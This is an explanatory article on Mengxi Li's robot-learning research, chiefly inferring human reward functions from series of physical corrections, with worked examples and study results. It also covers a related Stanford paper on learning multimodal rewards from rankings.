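# Mengxi Li and learning human objectives from physical corrections and rankings

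## Who is Mengxi Li, and which papers are Li's?

Mengxi Li is an electrical engineer who did doctoral research on robot learning at Stanford University from 2018 to 2023. In robot learning, a machine acquires its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Part of Li's work concerns the difficulty that nobody can write down in advance everything they want from a robot that shares a room with them. Someone who wants a bag of groceries on the table also wants the bag in one piece, but may only think to say so when the robot starts to stretch it. The general problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want is called value alignment. Reward learning is the attempt to infer such wishes from what people do or say. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) attempted this in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, using the pushes and pulls with which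 people correct a robot's arms.

Another 2021 paper from the same Stanford laboratory, on learning from rankings, is relevant to many of the same questions, but Li did not write it.

### Career and publications

According to Li's web page, *About Me*, Li earned a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2018, after doing research there under Jun Zhu and an internship at the University of Toronto with Raquel Urtasun. Li then went straight to Stanford for a doctorate in electrical engineering, advised by Dorsa Sadigh, whose group ILIAD studies robots that interact with people, and Jeannette Bohg, who works on robot manipulation. In the dissertation, *Learning to Adapt for Intelligent Robot Behavior*, Li (2023) recalls having had no research experience in robotics before the doctorate.

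The alumni list on Stanford ILIAD's *People* page has Li as a doctoral student from 2018 to 2023, with a first job afterwards at Citadel Securities, a trading firm. Li may have changed jobs since. The list is more current than *About Me*, as it includes students who graduated in 2026. *About Me* still describes Li as a "Ph.D. candidate", but the page is undated and its newest entry is a conference paper from May 2023, so the text was probably written near the end of the doctorate.

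Li's page lists nine papers. Eight of them, and the dissertation, also appear in Stanford ILIAD's *Publications*; the ninth is undergraduate work. The dissertation groups the main papers by what the robot has to adapt to. The first part is about people and covers the 2020 joystick study, the corrections paper, and two papers with Minae Kwon (2019 and 2021), both called *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams*. The second part is about other robots and is based on a 2019 paper about roles. The third part is about tasks, and in it the robot gets a new tool.

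Three papers on the list fall outside this scheme. Li co-authored *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, on steering an arm with a simple controller, and *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021). The undergraduate paper, *Smooth Neighbors on Teacher Graphs* (2018), is about semi-supervised learning, or learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The joystick study also uses this idea. *Prim-LAfD* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2022), which is on neither list, is about using demonstrations to teach robots to insert parts. Li is the fourth of its six authors, with the same Stanford e-mail address as on the other papers.

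Other researchers are also named Mengxi Li, and automatic profiles mix them up. Rankless, a site that compiles such profiles, lists a single "Mengxi Li" who has co-authored with Kwon and Sadigh and also works on coal and ceramics. Publication or citation counts from such a page are useless for assessing any one of these researchers.

Neither Li's page nor the lab's list has a paper on rankings under Li's name. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) is by Vivek Myers, Erdem Bıyık, Nima Anari and Dorsa Sadigh, according to both its title page and the lab's list. Bıyık also made it a section of his dissertation, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022). The acknowledgments of Li's dissertation list Bıyık among the labmates, not the co-authors. The rankings paper is easy to confuse with Li's paper on corrections because both came out of the same lab in the same year,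 both infer rewards from human input, and Sadigh is the last author of each.

### A joystick that fits its user

A robot arm with seven joints has more degrees of freedom than a two-axis joystick can control directly. One solution is a learned controller, a neural network that turns the joystick's two numbers into seven joint velocities suited to the arm's current position. Each push of the stick then produces a sensible motion, but which direction produces which motion is an arbitrary result of training. In *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, Li, Losey and colleagues (2020) kept that controller unchanged and put a second, small network in front of it. This network takes the user's push h and the robot's state s, and outputs the command z = f(h, s) that makes the controller do what the user meant. The state is an input because the motion a user expects from a push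 depends on it. Pushing forward means "toward the cup" while the gripper is empty, but may well mean "tip the cup" once the robot is holding one.

To train the network, the researchers ran the usual question backwards. The robot makes a movement, and the user then indicates which joystick input would have felt right for it. Nobody needs to guess at an intention, because the movement comes first and the user supplies the label. The trouble is that each label costs some of the user's patience, and a network that has seen only ten of them will overfit. So Li and colleagues built in three assumptions about what people expect from any control:

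- It is proportional: half the push moves the robot's hand half as far.
- It is reversible: a push followed by the opposite push brings the hand back to where it was.
- It is consistent: the same push from two nearby positions has nearly the same effect.

Each assumption becomes a penalty during training. For reversibility, let T(h, s) be the state that the robot reaches from s after the push h, and Ψ(s) the position of its hand. The penalty is

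[Ψ(s) − Ψ(T(−h, T(h, s)))]²

which is zero when the second push exactly undoes the first. No human answer appears anywhere in that expression. The researchers could therefore apply it to movements that nobody had labelled, and in simulation they trained on 1,000 of those next to 10 labelled ones (2,000 next to 20 in the hardest task).

In simulation, adding any one of the assumptions made the network about twice as accurate as training it on labels alone. Using all three worked best, even when the simulated user's labels were very noisy. Li and colleagues then had ten volunteers control a real robot arm in three tasks: steering around an obstacle (after answering 7 questions), pouring from a cup into two bowls (10 questions), and fetching a cup and pouring from it (30 questions). With all three assumptions, the volunteers finished sooner on average, moved the arm along shorter paths and spent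 less of their time undoing their own moves. They also rated this version higher than both alternatives on every survey question. With the network trained on labels alone, some volunteers could not finish because no direction of the joystick produced the movement they needed.

The two alternatives in that study were rather weak, though: the raw controller with its accidental directions and the starved network. A hand-tuned mapping, the alternative an engineer would think of first, appeared only in the simulations, where it did clearly worse than the learned ones. The volunteers were on average just under 24 years old, with no indication that any of them needed an assistive arm, so how well the method serves disabled users is still unknown.

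Li and colleagues call f an "alignment model", a term easily confused with value alignment. The robot in this study learns what a push means, but the user does all the steering, and the robot never estimates what the user is trying to achieve.

### Two robots that read each other's moves

In *Learning from My Partner's Actions* (Losey, Li and colleagues, 2019), two robots carry a table with no user to label their pushes. Losey and Li contributed equally to the paper. Each robot sees only some of the obstacles in the room, and neither can send messages. If the table suddenly swings left, the partner may have seen an obstacle, or it may be reacting to what the first robot just did. To tell these apart, the first robot needs a model of its partner, which contains a model of the first robot, and so on without end.

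Giving each robot a role, speaker or listener, ends the regress. A speaker acts only on its own observations, so its behaviour no longer depends on the listener's. A listener assumes that its partner is a speaker, works out what the partner must have seen to move as it did, and acts on both sets of observations.

Fixed roles are not enough, however, because a robot that always speaks never learns what its partner sees. Losey and colleagues prove this with a small linear system in which one robot always speaks. The system is stable only if both its eigenvalues have negative real parts. The eigenvalues are 1 ± √(−K), where K is how strongly the speaker reacts to its own observation. If K is positive, both real parts are 1, and if K is negative, one eigenvalue is greater than 1, so no choice of K makes the system stable.

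If the robots swap roles quickly, they can in principle do as well as a team that shares everything. With full information, a robot would make the move a\*. As speaker, it instead makes ā, a move that reveals what it observes. As listener, it makes 2a\* − ā, which compensates for the earlier move so that the two average to a\*. The match is exact only when the swaps are infinitely fast and a single move can reveal everything the robot observes.

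How fast is fast enough? Losey and colleagues simulated the table-carrying task in 1,000 random layouts. A fully informed team reached the goal in every one of them, and the teams without messages did so at these rates:

| Obstacles | Swap every step | Swap every 16 steps | Fixed speaker and listener | Both always speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5% | 82.7% | 87.2% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 65.6% | 73.5% | 54.5% |
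| 8 | 92.4% | 43.4% | 53.9% | 30.5% |

Swapping roles slowly is worse than never swapping. The table also shows the favorable case, in which the robots know the obstacles' shape beforehand and perceive each other's moves perfectly. With noise added and eight obstacles, the fast-swapping team succeeded 51.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for robots that exchanged equally noisy messages at every step. When two real robot arms had to set down a rod, only the team that swapped roles every half second succeeded, while the fixed-role teams hit an obstacle. Losey and colleagues don't report the number of trials for this test, so it is best treated as a demonstration.

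In the dissertation, Li connects the roles paper to the corrections paper because in both, the robot has to infer other agents' intentions from their actions, which are only weak signals. Any such inference requires an assumption about why the agent acted. The robots in the roles paper have that assumption built in, but for people, someone has to choose a model, which may not fit.

### Reshaping the tool

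The last part of the dissertation changes the robot's hardware and leaves its motion as it is. In *Learning Tool Morphology for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks with Differentiable Simulation*, which appeared at a robotics conference in 2023, Li, Antonova and colleagues (2022) describe a tool's shape with seven to nine numbers, such as the lengths of its segments, and test it in a differentiable simulator. Like an ordinary simulator, it predicts what the rope or the pea will do, but it also computes the gradient, which is how much the result would improve or worsen if each point on the tool's surface moved a little. The chain rule turns this into a gradient for the seven to nine numbers, and an optimizer adjusts them step by step. For winding a rope, the optimizer minimizes how far the rope drops after the robot has wound it around the tool.

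A tool optimized for one starting position may fail from another. Averaging over hundreds of positions at every step takes a lot of computation. Contact also makes the objective jagged, because a tiny change of shape can decide whether the rope slips off, and the optimizer gets stuck. Li and colleagues drew 100 or 200 variations of the task and optimized the tool on five at a time. To keep the tool working on earlier variations, they penalized any new shape that behaved differently from the previous one on a sample of them. They also let each batch change only the two shape parameters with the largest gradients. In simulation, over ten runs per task, this did better than optimizing on a single batch or going through the batches without the two safeguards.

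The researchers then 3D-printed the initial and optimized shapes for two of the three tasks. The optimized winding tool kept its rope on through a full turn in all five trials, while the initial shape did so in one of five. The optimized pusher got a small ball into a dustpan in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 for the initial shape. The pushing result is more reliable, since five trials are very few. These results are good evidence that the optimized tools work outside the simulator, but because they compare each tool only with its starting shape, only the simulations test whether training on successive variations makes the difference.

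An engineer decides that the rope should stay up and writes a formula for that goal, and the optimizer uses the formula to find a solution. None of this involves anyone's preferences.

### The basic concepts of reward learning

Reward learning is used when nobody can supply that formula. The person can recognize a good result when they see one, and the robot has to infer the scoring rule behind that judgement. Li describes the standard components of reward learning in the dissertation's chapter on corrections.

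A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states a robot passes through during a task. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its length or its distance from an obstacle, and Φ(ξ) is the list of all its feature values. A reward function is a rule that scores trajectories. Here it is a weighted sum:

R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

The reward is the sum of each feature value multiplied by its weight. The reward weights θ represent how much each feature matters to the person. The engineer chooses the features, leaving only the weights to learn.

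Suppose a robot can carry a mug to a shelf by two routes. The direct route is 1 metre long and passes above an open laptop for 2 seconds. The detour is 2 metres long and avoids the laptop. If the features are length and seconds above the laptop, Φ is (1, 2) for the direct route and (2, 0) for the detour. The person's weights could be θ₁ = (−1, 0) or θ₂ = (−1, −1). Under θ₁, only length counts, so the direct route scores −1 and the detour −2. Under θ₂, time above the laptop also counts, so the direct route scores −3 and the detour −2.

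The person picks the detour. If people always chose perfectly, this would rule out θ₁, because someone with those weights would never take the detour. But people misjudge distances and get distracted, so researchers usually assume the noisily rational model, in which people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ; θ))

If there are two routes, a person with weights θ₂ takes the detour with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻³), or about 0.73. A person with weights θ₁ takes it with probability about 0.27.

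Bayes' rule turns these numbers around. The probability of a candidate after the choice is proportional to its probability before, multiplied by the probability it gave to what the person did:

P(θ | choice) ∝ P(choice | θ) · P(θ)

If both candidates started with a probability of 0.5, θ₂ now has a probability of 0.73. A second detour on another day raises it to 0.88. The robot never becomes certain, and a few direct routes would raise the probability of θ₁ again.

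The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. If θ₂ were ten times larger, the model would predict the detour with near certainty, so large weights describe someone who acts on their preferences very reliably.

The step from 0.73 to 0.88 also assumes that the second choice is connected to the first only through the weights. That is reasonable enough for a mug on two different days, but much less so for several pushes within one task, where a person may make the second push only to fix what the first one disturbed.

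## How can a robot learn what a person wants from a series of pushes?

Li and Canberk introduce the problem with an example in which two robot arms carry a bag of groceries between them towards a wet patch on one side of a table. The person wants the bag on the other side, with the groceries neither squeezed nor spilled. Steering both arms at once is hard, so the person pushes one arm in the right direction. The other arm continues as before, and the bag loses its shape. The person then pushes the other arm too, which restores the bag's shape.

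If the robot considers only the first push, its only evidence is that the person moved the bag towards a new goal and squashed it on the way. This suggests that the person doesn't care much about the bag's shape, when in fact they do.

### Learning from one push, or only from the end result

Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its plan, and the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong. Their robot works out what its whole trajectory would look like if it followed the push (ξ_H), compares the features of that trajectory with those of its own plan (ξ_R), and shifts its weights by the difference:

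θ_new = θ_old + η[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Here η is a step size. If the pushed trajectory stays farther from the person than the planned one, the robot increases the weight on distance. It then replans immediately and does the rest of the task differently.

Ten volunteers tried this on an arm that carried a cup at a bad tilt, too high above the table, or over a laptop. They needed less force and time than with an arm that returned to its original plan after a push, and the cup's path came closer to the desired one. However, each task had only one feature to fix, so there was little else a push could make worse.

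Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that pushes, like the two trips with the mug, are connected only through the weights (conditionally independent), so the probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of its pushes. With the grocery bag, this rule would raise the weight on distortion after the first push, as if the person liked a squashed bag. It would lower the weight again after the second push, but by then the robot would already have replanned with the wrong weights.

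The other option is to wait until the person has finished. In Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2015), *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, the robot proposes a trajectory, the user returns a slightly better one, and the robot updates its weights and proposes another. Although the user never has to produce an ideal trajectory, Jain and colleagues prove that the robot's shortfall in reward shrinks at the same asymptotic rate as for algorithms that need ideal trajectories.

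Learning after the task is too late for a robot that is already holding a bag. Li and Canberk also point out that the final trajectory can be misleading. Because the person corrected one arm at a time, the bag may have the right shape in some parts of the trajectory and the right distance from the obstacles in others, but not both throughout.

### Scoring the whole series

Li and Canberk's method keeps the immediate learning of the first approach but scores all the pushes together. It starts by converting forces into trajectories. If ξ₀ is the robot's initial plan and aᵢ is the force of the i-th push, then

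ξᵢ = ξᵢ₋₁ + μA⁻¹aᵢ

The matrix A determines how the push spreads along the trajectory, and μ determines how far the trajectory bends. After K pushes there are K corrected trajectories, each built on the one before, but the robot has not yet learned anything from them.

The initial plan is supposed to be the best trajectory under the robot's first guess at the weights, but the paper defines it with an "argmin", which would select the trajectory with the lowest reward. Li repeats this in the dissertation. Every later formula treats θ · Φ(ξ) as something to maximize, so the line should almost certainly read "argmax". The slip may come from the work of Bajcsy and colleagues, who write "arg max" at the same step but treat θ · Φ(ξ) as a cost in their experiments.

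Next, the robot computes what Li and Canberk call the accumulated evidence for a candidate θ:

D = Σᵢ αᴷ⁻ⁱ R(ξᵢ; θ) − γ Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖²

The first sum adds up the rewards of all the corrected trajectories, including the intermediate ones. If the discount α is below 1, older trajectories count for less. The second sum is the person's effort, weighted by γ. This formula rests on two assumptions about people: they won't crush the bag on the way just to save a push, and they don't push for no reason.

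D can't be compared directly between candidates, because some reward functions give high scores to nearly everything. A reward function that ignores the bag, for example, never subtracts anything for squashing it. So the robot compares D with the highest value that any series of K pushes could have reached under the same θ. Calling that value D\*, the likelihood is

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | θ) ≈ exp(D) / exp(D\*) = exp(D − D\*)

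This ratio is 1 if the person did as well as possible given those weights, and it falls exponentially with the shortfall. The exact denominator is an integral over every possible series of pushes, which is intractable, so Li and Canberk use Laplace's method to approximate it by its largest term.

The effort term affects the comparison between candidates only through D\*, because the effort the person actually made is the same for every θ and cancels. If someone with weights θ could have got what they wanted with less pushing, D\* is higher for that θ, which makes that candidate less probable.

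Finding D\* requires choosing when to push, which is a discrete choice, and the direction and strength of each push, which are continuous. The algorithm picks a set of push times at random, uses gradients to find the best forces for those times, and repeats this with new times, keeping the best result. This doesn't depend on what the person does, so the robot can do it before the task and store the results. During the task, it only has to compute D for the actual pushes, look up D\*, update its beliefs with Bayes' rule and plan a new trajectory.

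The formulas don't make clear how to account for replanning between pushes. Each corrected trajectory builds on the previous one, starting from the initial plan, and D\* assumes the same. But if the robot replans after the first push, the second push acts on a different trajectory.

### The grocery bag in numbers

This example is not from the paper, and it leaves out the discount and the penalty for effort. Its only two features are progress towards the new goal and distortion of the bag. A careful person scores a trajectory as progress minus three times distortion, while an indifferent person counts only progress.

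| Trajectory | Progress | Distortion | Careful | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After push one | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| After push two, on the other arm | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| If push two had been on the first arm again | 3 | 2 | −3 | 3 |

The person may do nothing at any step. The robot starts with equal probabilities for the two kinds of person, then observes a first push on one arm and a second push on the other.

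Suppose the robot scores each push against the best option at that step. For a careful person, the best first step is to do nothing (0), so push one falls short by 2. Push two is the best option, so the likelihood of both pushes is e⁻² × 1, or 0.14. For an indifferent person, push one is the best option, but push two falls short by 1 because pushing the first arm again would have scored 3. The likelihood is 1 × e⁻¹, or 0.37. The probability that the person is careful is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.37), or about 27%.

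Now suppose the robot scores the series. A careful person gets −2 + 2 = 0, and no other series does better, so the likelihood is 1. An indifferent person gets 1 + 2 = 3 but could have had 1 + 3 = 4, so the likelihood is again e⁻¹. The probability that the person is careful is now 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%.

The person's behaviour is the same in both calculations. The first gives the wrong answer because it assumes that someone who pushes the arm isn't thinking about the next push. The second treats the squashed bag as something the person accepted to get what came afterwards.

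With no discount, a careful person would be just as happy to do nothing, since that also scores 0. Counting the first corrected trajectory at half weight breaks the tie and still gives 73%.

### The two experiments

Li and Canberk tested the method with people, first in a web browser and then on real robot arms. Researchers can't observe a person's true reward weights, so Li and Canberk assigned them. They told each participant which features mattered most, showed an ideal trajectory by that standard, and asked the participant to correct the robot's motion to match it as closely as possible with as little effort as possible. They compared the method with one that scores each correction independently and one that compares only the final trajectory with the initial one, and measured how often each method picked the assigned weights from a short list of candidates.

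In the browser study, 15 people used the arrow keys to redirect one or two simulated robots that were heading for the wrong goal. The robots also had to avoid a danger zone, take a short route and, if there were two, keep a constant distance from each other. Participants could correct only one robot at a time. Scoring the corrections as a series worked better than scoring each one independently, both with one robot and with two. The final-trajectory method did about as well as scoring the series with one robot, but much worse with two. This fits the explanation that a person can steer one robot almost perfectly, so the end result reflects nearly everything the person meant.

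In the in-person study, nine people corrected two robot arms carrying a real grocery bag, in five episodes each. With three candidate reward functions, guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy | Episodes out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole series | 82.2% | 37 |
| Final trajectory only | 53.3% | 24 |
| Each correction independently | 31.1% | 14 |

The independent method did no better than guessing, but its errors followed a pattern. In some episodes, the robot initially gave the right candidate a high probability, then lowered it as more pushes came in, as one would expect if each push disturbs something that the next one has to repair.

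The gap between 37 and 14 episodes is too large to be luck. The gap between 37 and 24 is less certain, because the 45 episodes come from only nine people, whose results varied a lot, and Li and Canberk report no significance test. The researchers also knew that no single push could satisfy the person in this task. That makes it a fair test of whether the method solves the problem it was designed for, but it doesn't show how often that problem comes up in ordinary use.

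A more basic limitation is that the participants were told to behave much as the model assumes, by aiming for the best trajectory with the least effort. People at home may push out of impatience or change their minds halfway. The study also measured only how accurately the robot inferred what people wanted. Bajcsy and colleagues had measured how much force people needed and how well the robot then did the task. There are no such figures for the series method, so we don't know whether it saves people any pushing.

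In the dissertation, Li also notes that the method is limited in scale. The experiments used a short list of candidate weights. Inference time grows linearly with the length of that list, but the length grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten possible values for each of four weights make 10,000 candidates, each of which needs its own D\*. Li left continuous weights to future work.

### What later methods changed

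Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, dropped the list of candidates and trained a small ensemble of neural networks to score the robot's states, so nobody had to choose the features beforehand. The networks were trained to score a demonstration above slightly distorted copies of itself, a corrected piece of motion above the piece it replaced, and a trajectory the person preferred above the alternative. In tests with 15 simulated users and two cup-carrying tasks, combining all three kinds of input worked better than using one or two of them, and about as well as a method that was given all the relevant features from the start.

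This makes the method much more flexible, but it drops the connection between corrections that Li and Canberk had added. Its training objective has a separate term for each correction, so from the first push on the grocery bag, the networks would learn that a squashed bag is better than an intact one.

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, kept the connection between pushes and handled continuous weights. Their robot explores possible weights by repeatedly proposing a small change from θ to θ′ and deciding whether to accept it. The decision depends on the ratio of two intractable integrals, one for each set of weights. To avoid computing them, the robot simulates an extra trajectory that a person with weights θ′ might have produced. When the probabilities of this trajectory are included in the calculation, each integral appears in both the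 numerator and the denominator, so they cancel.

Ten people then physically corrected a robot arm in three tasks, again with assigned objectives. The robot estimated the weights more accurately when it treated the corrections as connected, regardless of how the integral was handled. This is the best evidence so far that Li and Canberk's central idea holds beyond the grocery bag and a list of three candidates. The evidence isn't fully independent, since Losey is an author of both papers, but the participants and most of the tasks were different.

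Hoegerman and Losey also examined the shortcut of replacing the integral with its largest term. They prove that it becomes exact as people's choices approach perfection, and they show in a small example that random sampling is more accurate when people's choices are noisy. In the grocery example, adding up all five possible series instead of taking the best one lowers the 73% to 66% and raises the figure for separate pushes from 27% to 39%. The shortcut therefore accounts for only part of the difference.

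Several papers from 2026 study parts of a correction that D leaves out, such as its timing. In Li and Canberk's method, the robot learns nothing while the person just watches. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, asked whether when someone steps in helps reveal the goal, using data from 120 people who supervised an arm as it put blocks into holes. At the start of a correction, timing combined with the position and direction of the person's movement gave a better estimate of the goal than either did alone, unless the data included corrections made in the last tenth of the trajectory. Once the person had let go of the arm, timing added nothing, because people usually let go very close to the goal.

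Wang and colleagues analysed only the first correction in each trial, to keep the problem tractable, so their results don't show how one push depends on another. But their data are a problem for any model that assumes people push only when they need to. In the study that produced the data, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), people intervened earlier when the robot seemed more competent, and some of their corrections were unnecessary. A robot that uses D would try to infer a reason for those pushes too.

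Another approach is to make each correction less ambiguous, so that the robot needs fewer of them. Someone who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, therefore let the person move the laptop while the robot repeats the same motion. In a scene with a cup next to the laptop, one of their models could identify which object mattered from movements of the laptop, but none could from movements of the arm. Ngui and colleagues generated all the corrections themselves, so it is still unknown whether ordinary users would find this natural. Moving objects also wouldn't help with the grocery bag, where the person objects to the motion itself.

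*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses human corrections only to determine when a robot may adjust its behaviour and in which directions. The robot then finds the adjustment by trial and error, using a reward for the task, rather than copying the corrections. This avoids reading too much into any single push, but it requires someone to have already specified the task reward, which Li and Canberk's robot has to infer.

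Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, reused the data on blocks and holes, looking at what happened before and after 876 corrections. They assumed that the person sees the robot's behaviour getting worse from moment to moment until they step in, and that they prefer the corrected motion to the one the robot had planned. Comparisons from before the correction were best for predicting when someone would intervene, and those from after it were very good for inferring the goal. A model that used both did well at both tasks, including for people it had not been trained on. It also beat an adapted version of MILE, an earlier model in which people intervene when they expect the robot to fall short of what they want by more than some threshold. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

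## What can rankings reveal that single comparisons cannot?

Li and Canberk assume that one set of reward weights explains every push their robot receives. That is reasonable when one person supervises one task, but two people who share a kitchen may want different things from the same robot, and one person may want different things on different days. In the rankings paper, which came from Li's lab though Li was not an author, Myers and colleagues try to learn several reward functions at once from feedback that isn't labeled with the function that produced it.

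Their example is a robot putting away a banana. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so the robot may knock something off. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of space but holds toys. People disagree about where the banana should go, and nobody is wrong. Sorting the feedback by person would leave less data for each reward function. It also wouldn't help with a usually timid driver who drives aggressively when in a hurry.

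### How pairwise comparisons hide disagreement

The simplest way to ask about preferences is to show someone two trajectories and ask which is better. Suppose half of a group ranks the shelves top, middle, bottom, and the other half ranks them bottom, middle, top. Whichever two shelves the robot asks about, the answers split evenly, as they would if everyone answered at random. A robot that fits a single reward function to these answers will score all three shelves the same, so it will be as likely to use the overfull middle shelf, which is nobody's first choice, as either of the others. Full rankings would have shown that only two of the six possible orders occur.

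Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that pairwise comparisons alone, however many there are, can't in general identify a mixture of two or more groups. Their proof lets every option have its own unrelated score. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the same few weights have to explain every comparison, so pairwise comparisons might be enough to separate some groups. But they still can't separate two equally large groups with exactly opposite weights. If one group prefers a trajectory with probability p, the other prefers it with probability 1 − p, so the average is always one half and the robot can't learn which feature the groups disagree about.

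*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a similar result for anonymous comparisons: they identify the overall direction of preference but not some of the distinctions behind a split. Knowing who gave each answer would help if each person answered often enough. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) gives the example of a dataset in which about 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes on language models, an average of fewer than three each.

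### The Plackett–Luce model

To learn from rankings, the robot needs a model of how people produce them. Myers and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of noisily rational choices. The person picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. For K trajectories, numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

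P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | θ) = ∏ᵢ exp(R(ξᵢ; θ)) / Σⱼ≥ᵢ exp(R(ξⱼ; θ))

Each factor represents one choice, and its denominator includes only the trajectories the person hasn't ranked yet. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, compare this to drawing balls from a bag, where better options are more likely to be drawn early.

For a multimodal reward, there are M sets of weights, θ₁ to θ_M, and each has a share α_m of the answers. The probability of a ranking is then the weighted average

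P(ranking) = Σₘ αₘ P(ranking | θₘ)

The three shelves, A, B and C, show what rankings add, even when people's answers are noisy. Suppose half the people give the shelves illustrative rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 1 and 2.

| What the robot observes | Two opposed groups | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| A first in a comparison of any pair containing A | 50% | 50% |
| Order A, B, C | 25.5% | 16.7% |
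| Order C, B, A | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Each of the other four orders | 12.2% | 16.7% |

Three options are too few in general, however. Zhao and colleagues prove that some mixtures of two Plackett–Luce models over three options produce exactly the same rankings as other such mixtures. The result that Myers and colleagues rely on is for longer rankings. If people rank K options, with K at least 6, a mixture of M models is generically identifiable whenever

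M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial, so rankings of six options are enough for two reward functions, rankings of eight options are enough for six functions, and rankings of ten are enough for 24. "Generically" means that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the possible parameter values. Zhao and colleagues assumed that people rank every available option. Myers and colleagues extended the result to a robot that repeatedly asks about different sets of K trajectories from a larger collection.

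The guarantee assumes unlimited data from people who follow the model. Even then, the rewards can be recovered only up to an additive constant, because adding 5 to every trajectory's reward doesn't change anyone's ranking.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhao and Xia show that rankings of four options can identify two models, as can a mix of questions that ask only for the best of two, three or four options. But ignoring such conditions is risky. Zhao and colleagues point to an analysis of an Irish election that sorted voters into four blocs based on their rankings of five candidates. Neither of Zhao and colleagues' positive results applies to that case, so a very different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

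### Fitting the mixture and choosing the questions

The robot starts with a broad prior over the weights and shares, then updates it with Bayes' rule after every ranking. It can't calculate the resulting distribution exactly, so it draws samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that tends to stay where the parameters explain the rankings well. One long walk can get stuck near a single good explanation, so Myers and colleagues run 100 walks of 200 steps and keep only the last point of each, which gives 100 plausible mixtures.

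These samples also help the robot decide what to ask next. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık's dissertation, says this matters because a comparison reveals much less than a demonstration, in which the robot sees what the person does at every step. One pairwise comparison provides at most one bit of information. A ranking of six trajectories has 720 possible answers and can provide up to 9.5 bits, but only if the robot can't already predict the answer and the person isn't just guessing.

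For a possible question Q, each sampled mixture Θᵢ generates an imaginary answer xᵢ. The robot then calculates

score(Q) = average over i of log [ P(xᵢ | Q, Θᵢ) / average over j of P(xᵢ | Q, Θⱼ) ]

The score estimates the information gain, or how much the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty. It is high when each mixture strongly predicts one answer but different mixtures predict different answers. There are far too many sets of six trajectories to try them all, so the robot searches by swapping one trajectory at a time. It plans only one question ahead, and Myers and colleagues note that this can be much worse than the best possible sequence of questions.

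### Simulations and user studies

Myers and colleagues tested the method on LunarLander, a simple video game about landing a spacecraft, for which they had 1,000 trajectories. They also tested it on the banana task, with 351 trajectories of a real Fetch robot.

In the first simulation, 100 pairs of artificial users with different weights each answered 15 randomly chosen ranking questions. The error of a model with two reward functions fell as the answers came in. The average error of a model with one reward function grew, mostly because of pairs whose weights were far apart.

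The next simulation, with 75 pairs, compared information gain with random choice and volume removal as ways of choosing the questions. Volume removal is an older method that can favour sets of nearly identical trajectories, which neither the robot nor the person can rank with confidence. In LunarLander, information gain needed about 35% less data than random choice and 60% less than volume removal to predict rankings equally well. In the banana task, it needed about 25% less than either. Information gain also recovered the weights more accurately in LunarLander, but the difference in the banana task was not significant.

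Two online user studies followed. In LunarLander, 24 participants ranked sets of six trajectories. Before each ranking, they were told that the goal was either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, but the algorithm was not given this goal. In the banana task, 26 participants worked in pairs and followed their own preferences, with one member of the pair chosen at random to answer each question. Every participant or pair answered 15 questions chosen by information gain, 15 chosen at random and 10 more to test the predictions.

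Learning was significantly faster with information gain in both studies. In LunarLander, 9 or 10 questions chosen this way were as good as 15 random ones. The banana task needed only about 10% fewer questions, and by the fifteenth question the two methods did about equally well.

After 15 random questions, the model with two reward functions gave the test rankings an average log-likelihood of −5.91 in LunarLander and −4.70 in the banana task. Treating all 720 orders as equally likely would give −6.58, so the model did only slightly better than chance in LunarLander. A baseline with one reward function scored −8.23 in LunarLander, which is worse than chance, and −5.21 in the banana task, where the difference between the two models was not significant. The baseline was weak because it used only the top trajectory from each ranking.

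None of these experiments compares rankings with pairwise comparisons, so the case for rankings depends on the theorems. The experiments mainly show that two reward functions can fit better than one and that choosing the questions well saves time. The user studies measured how well the robot predicted rankings, not whether each learned reward function matched one person or instruction.

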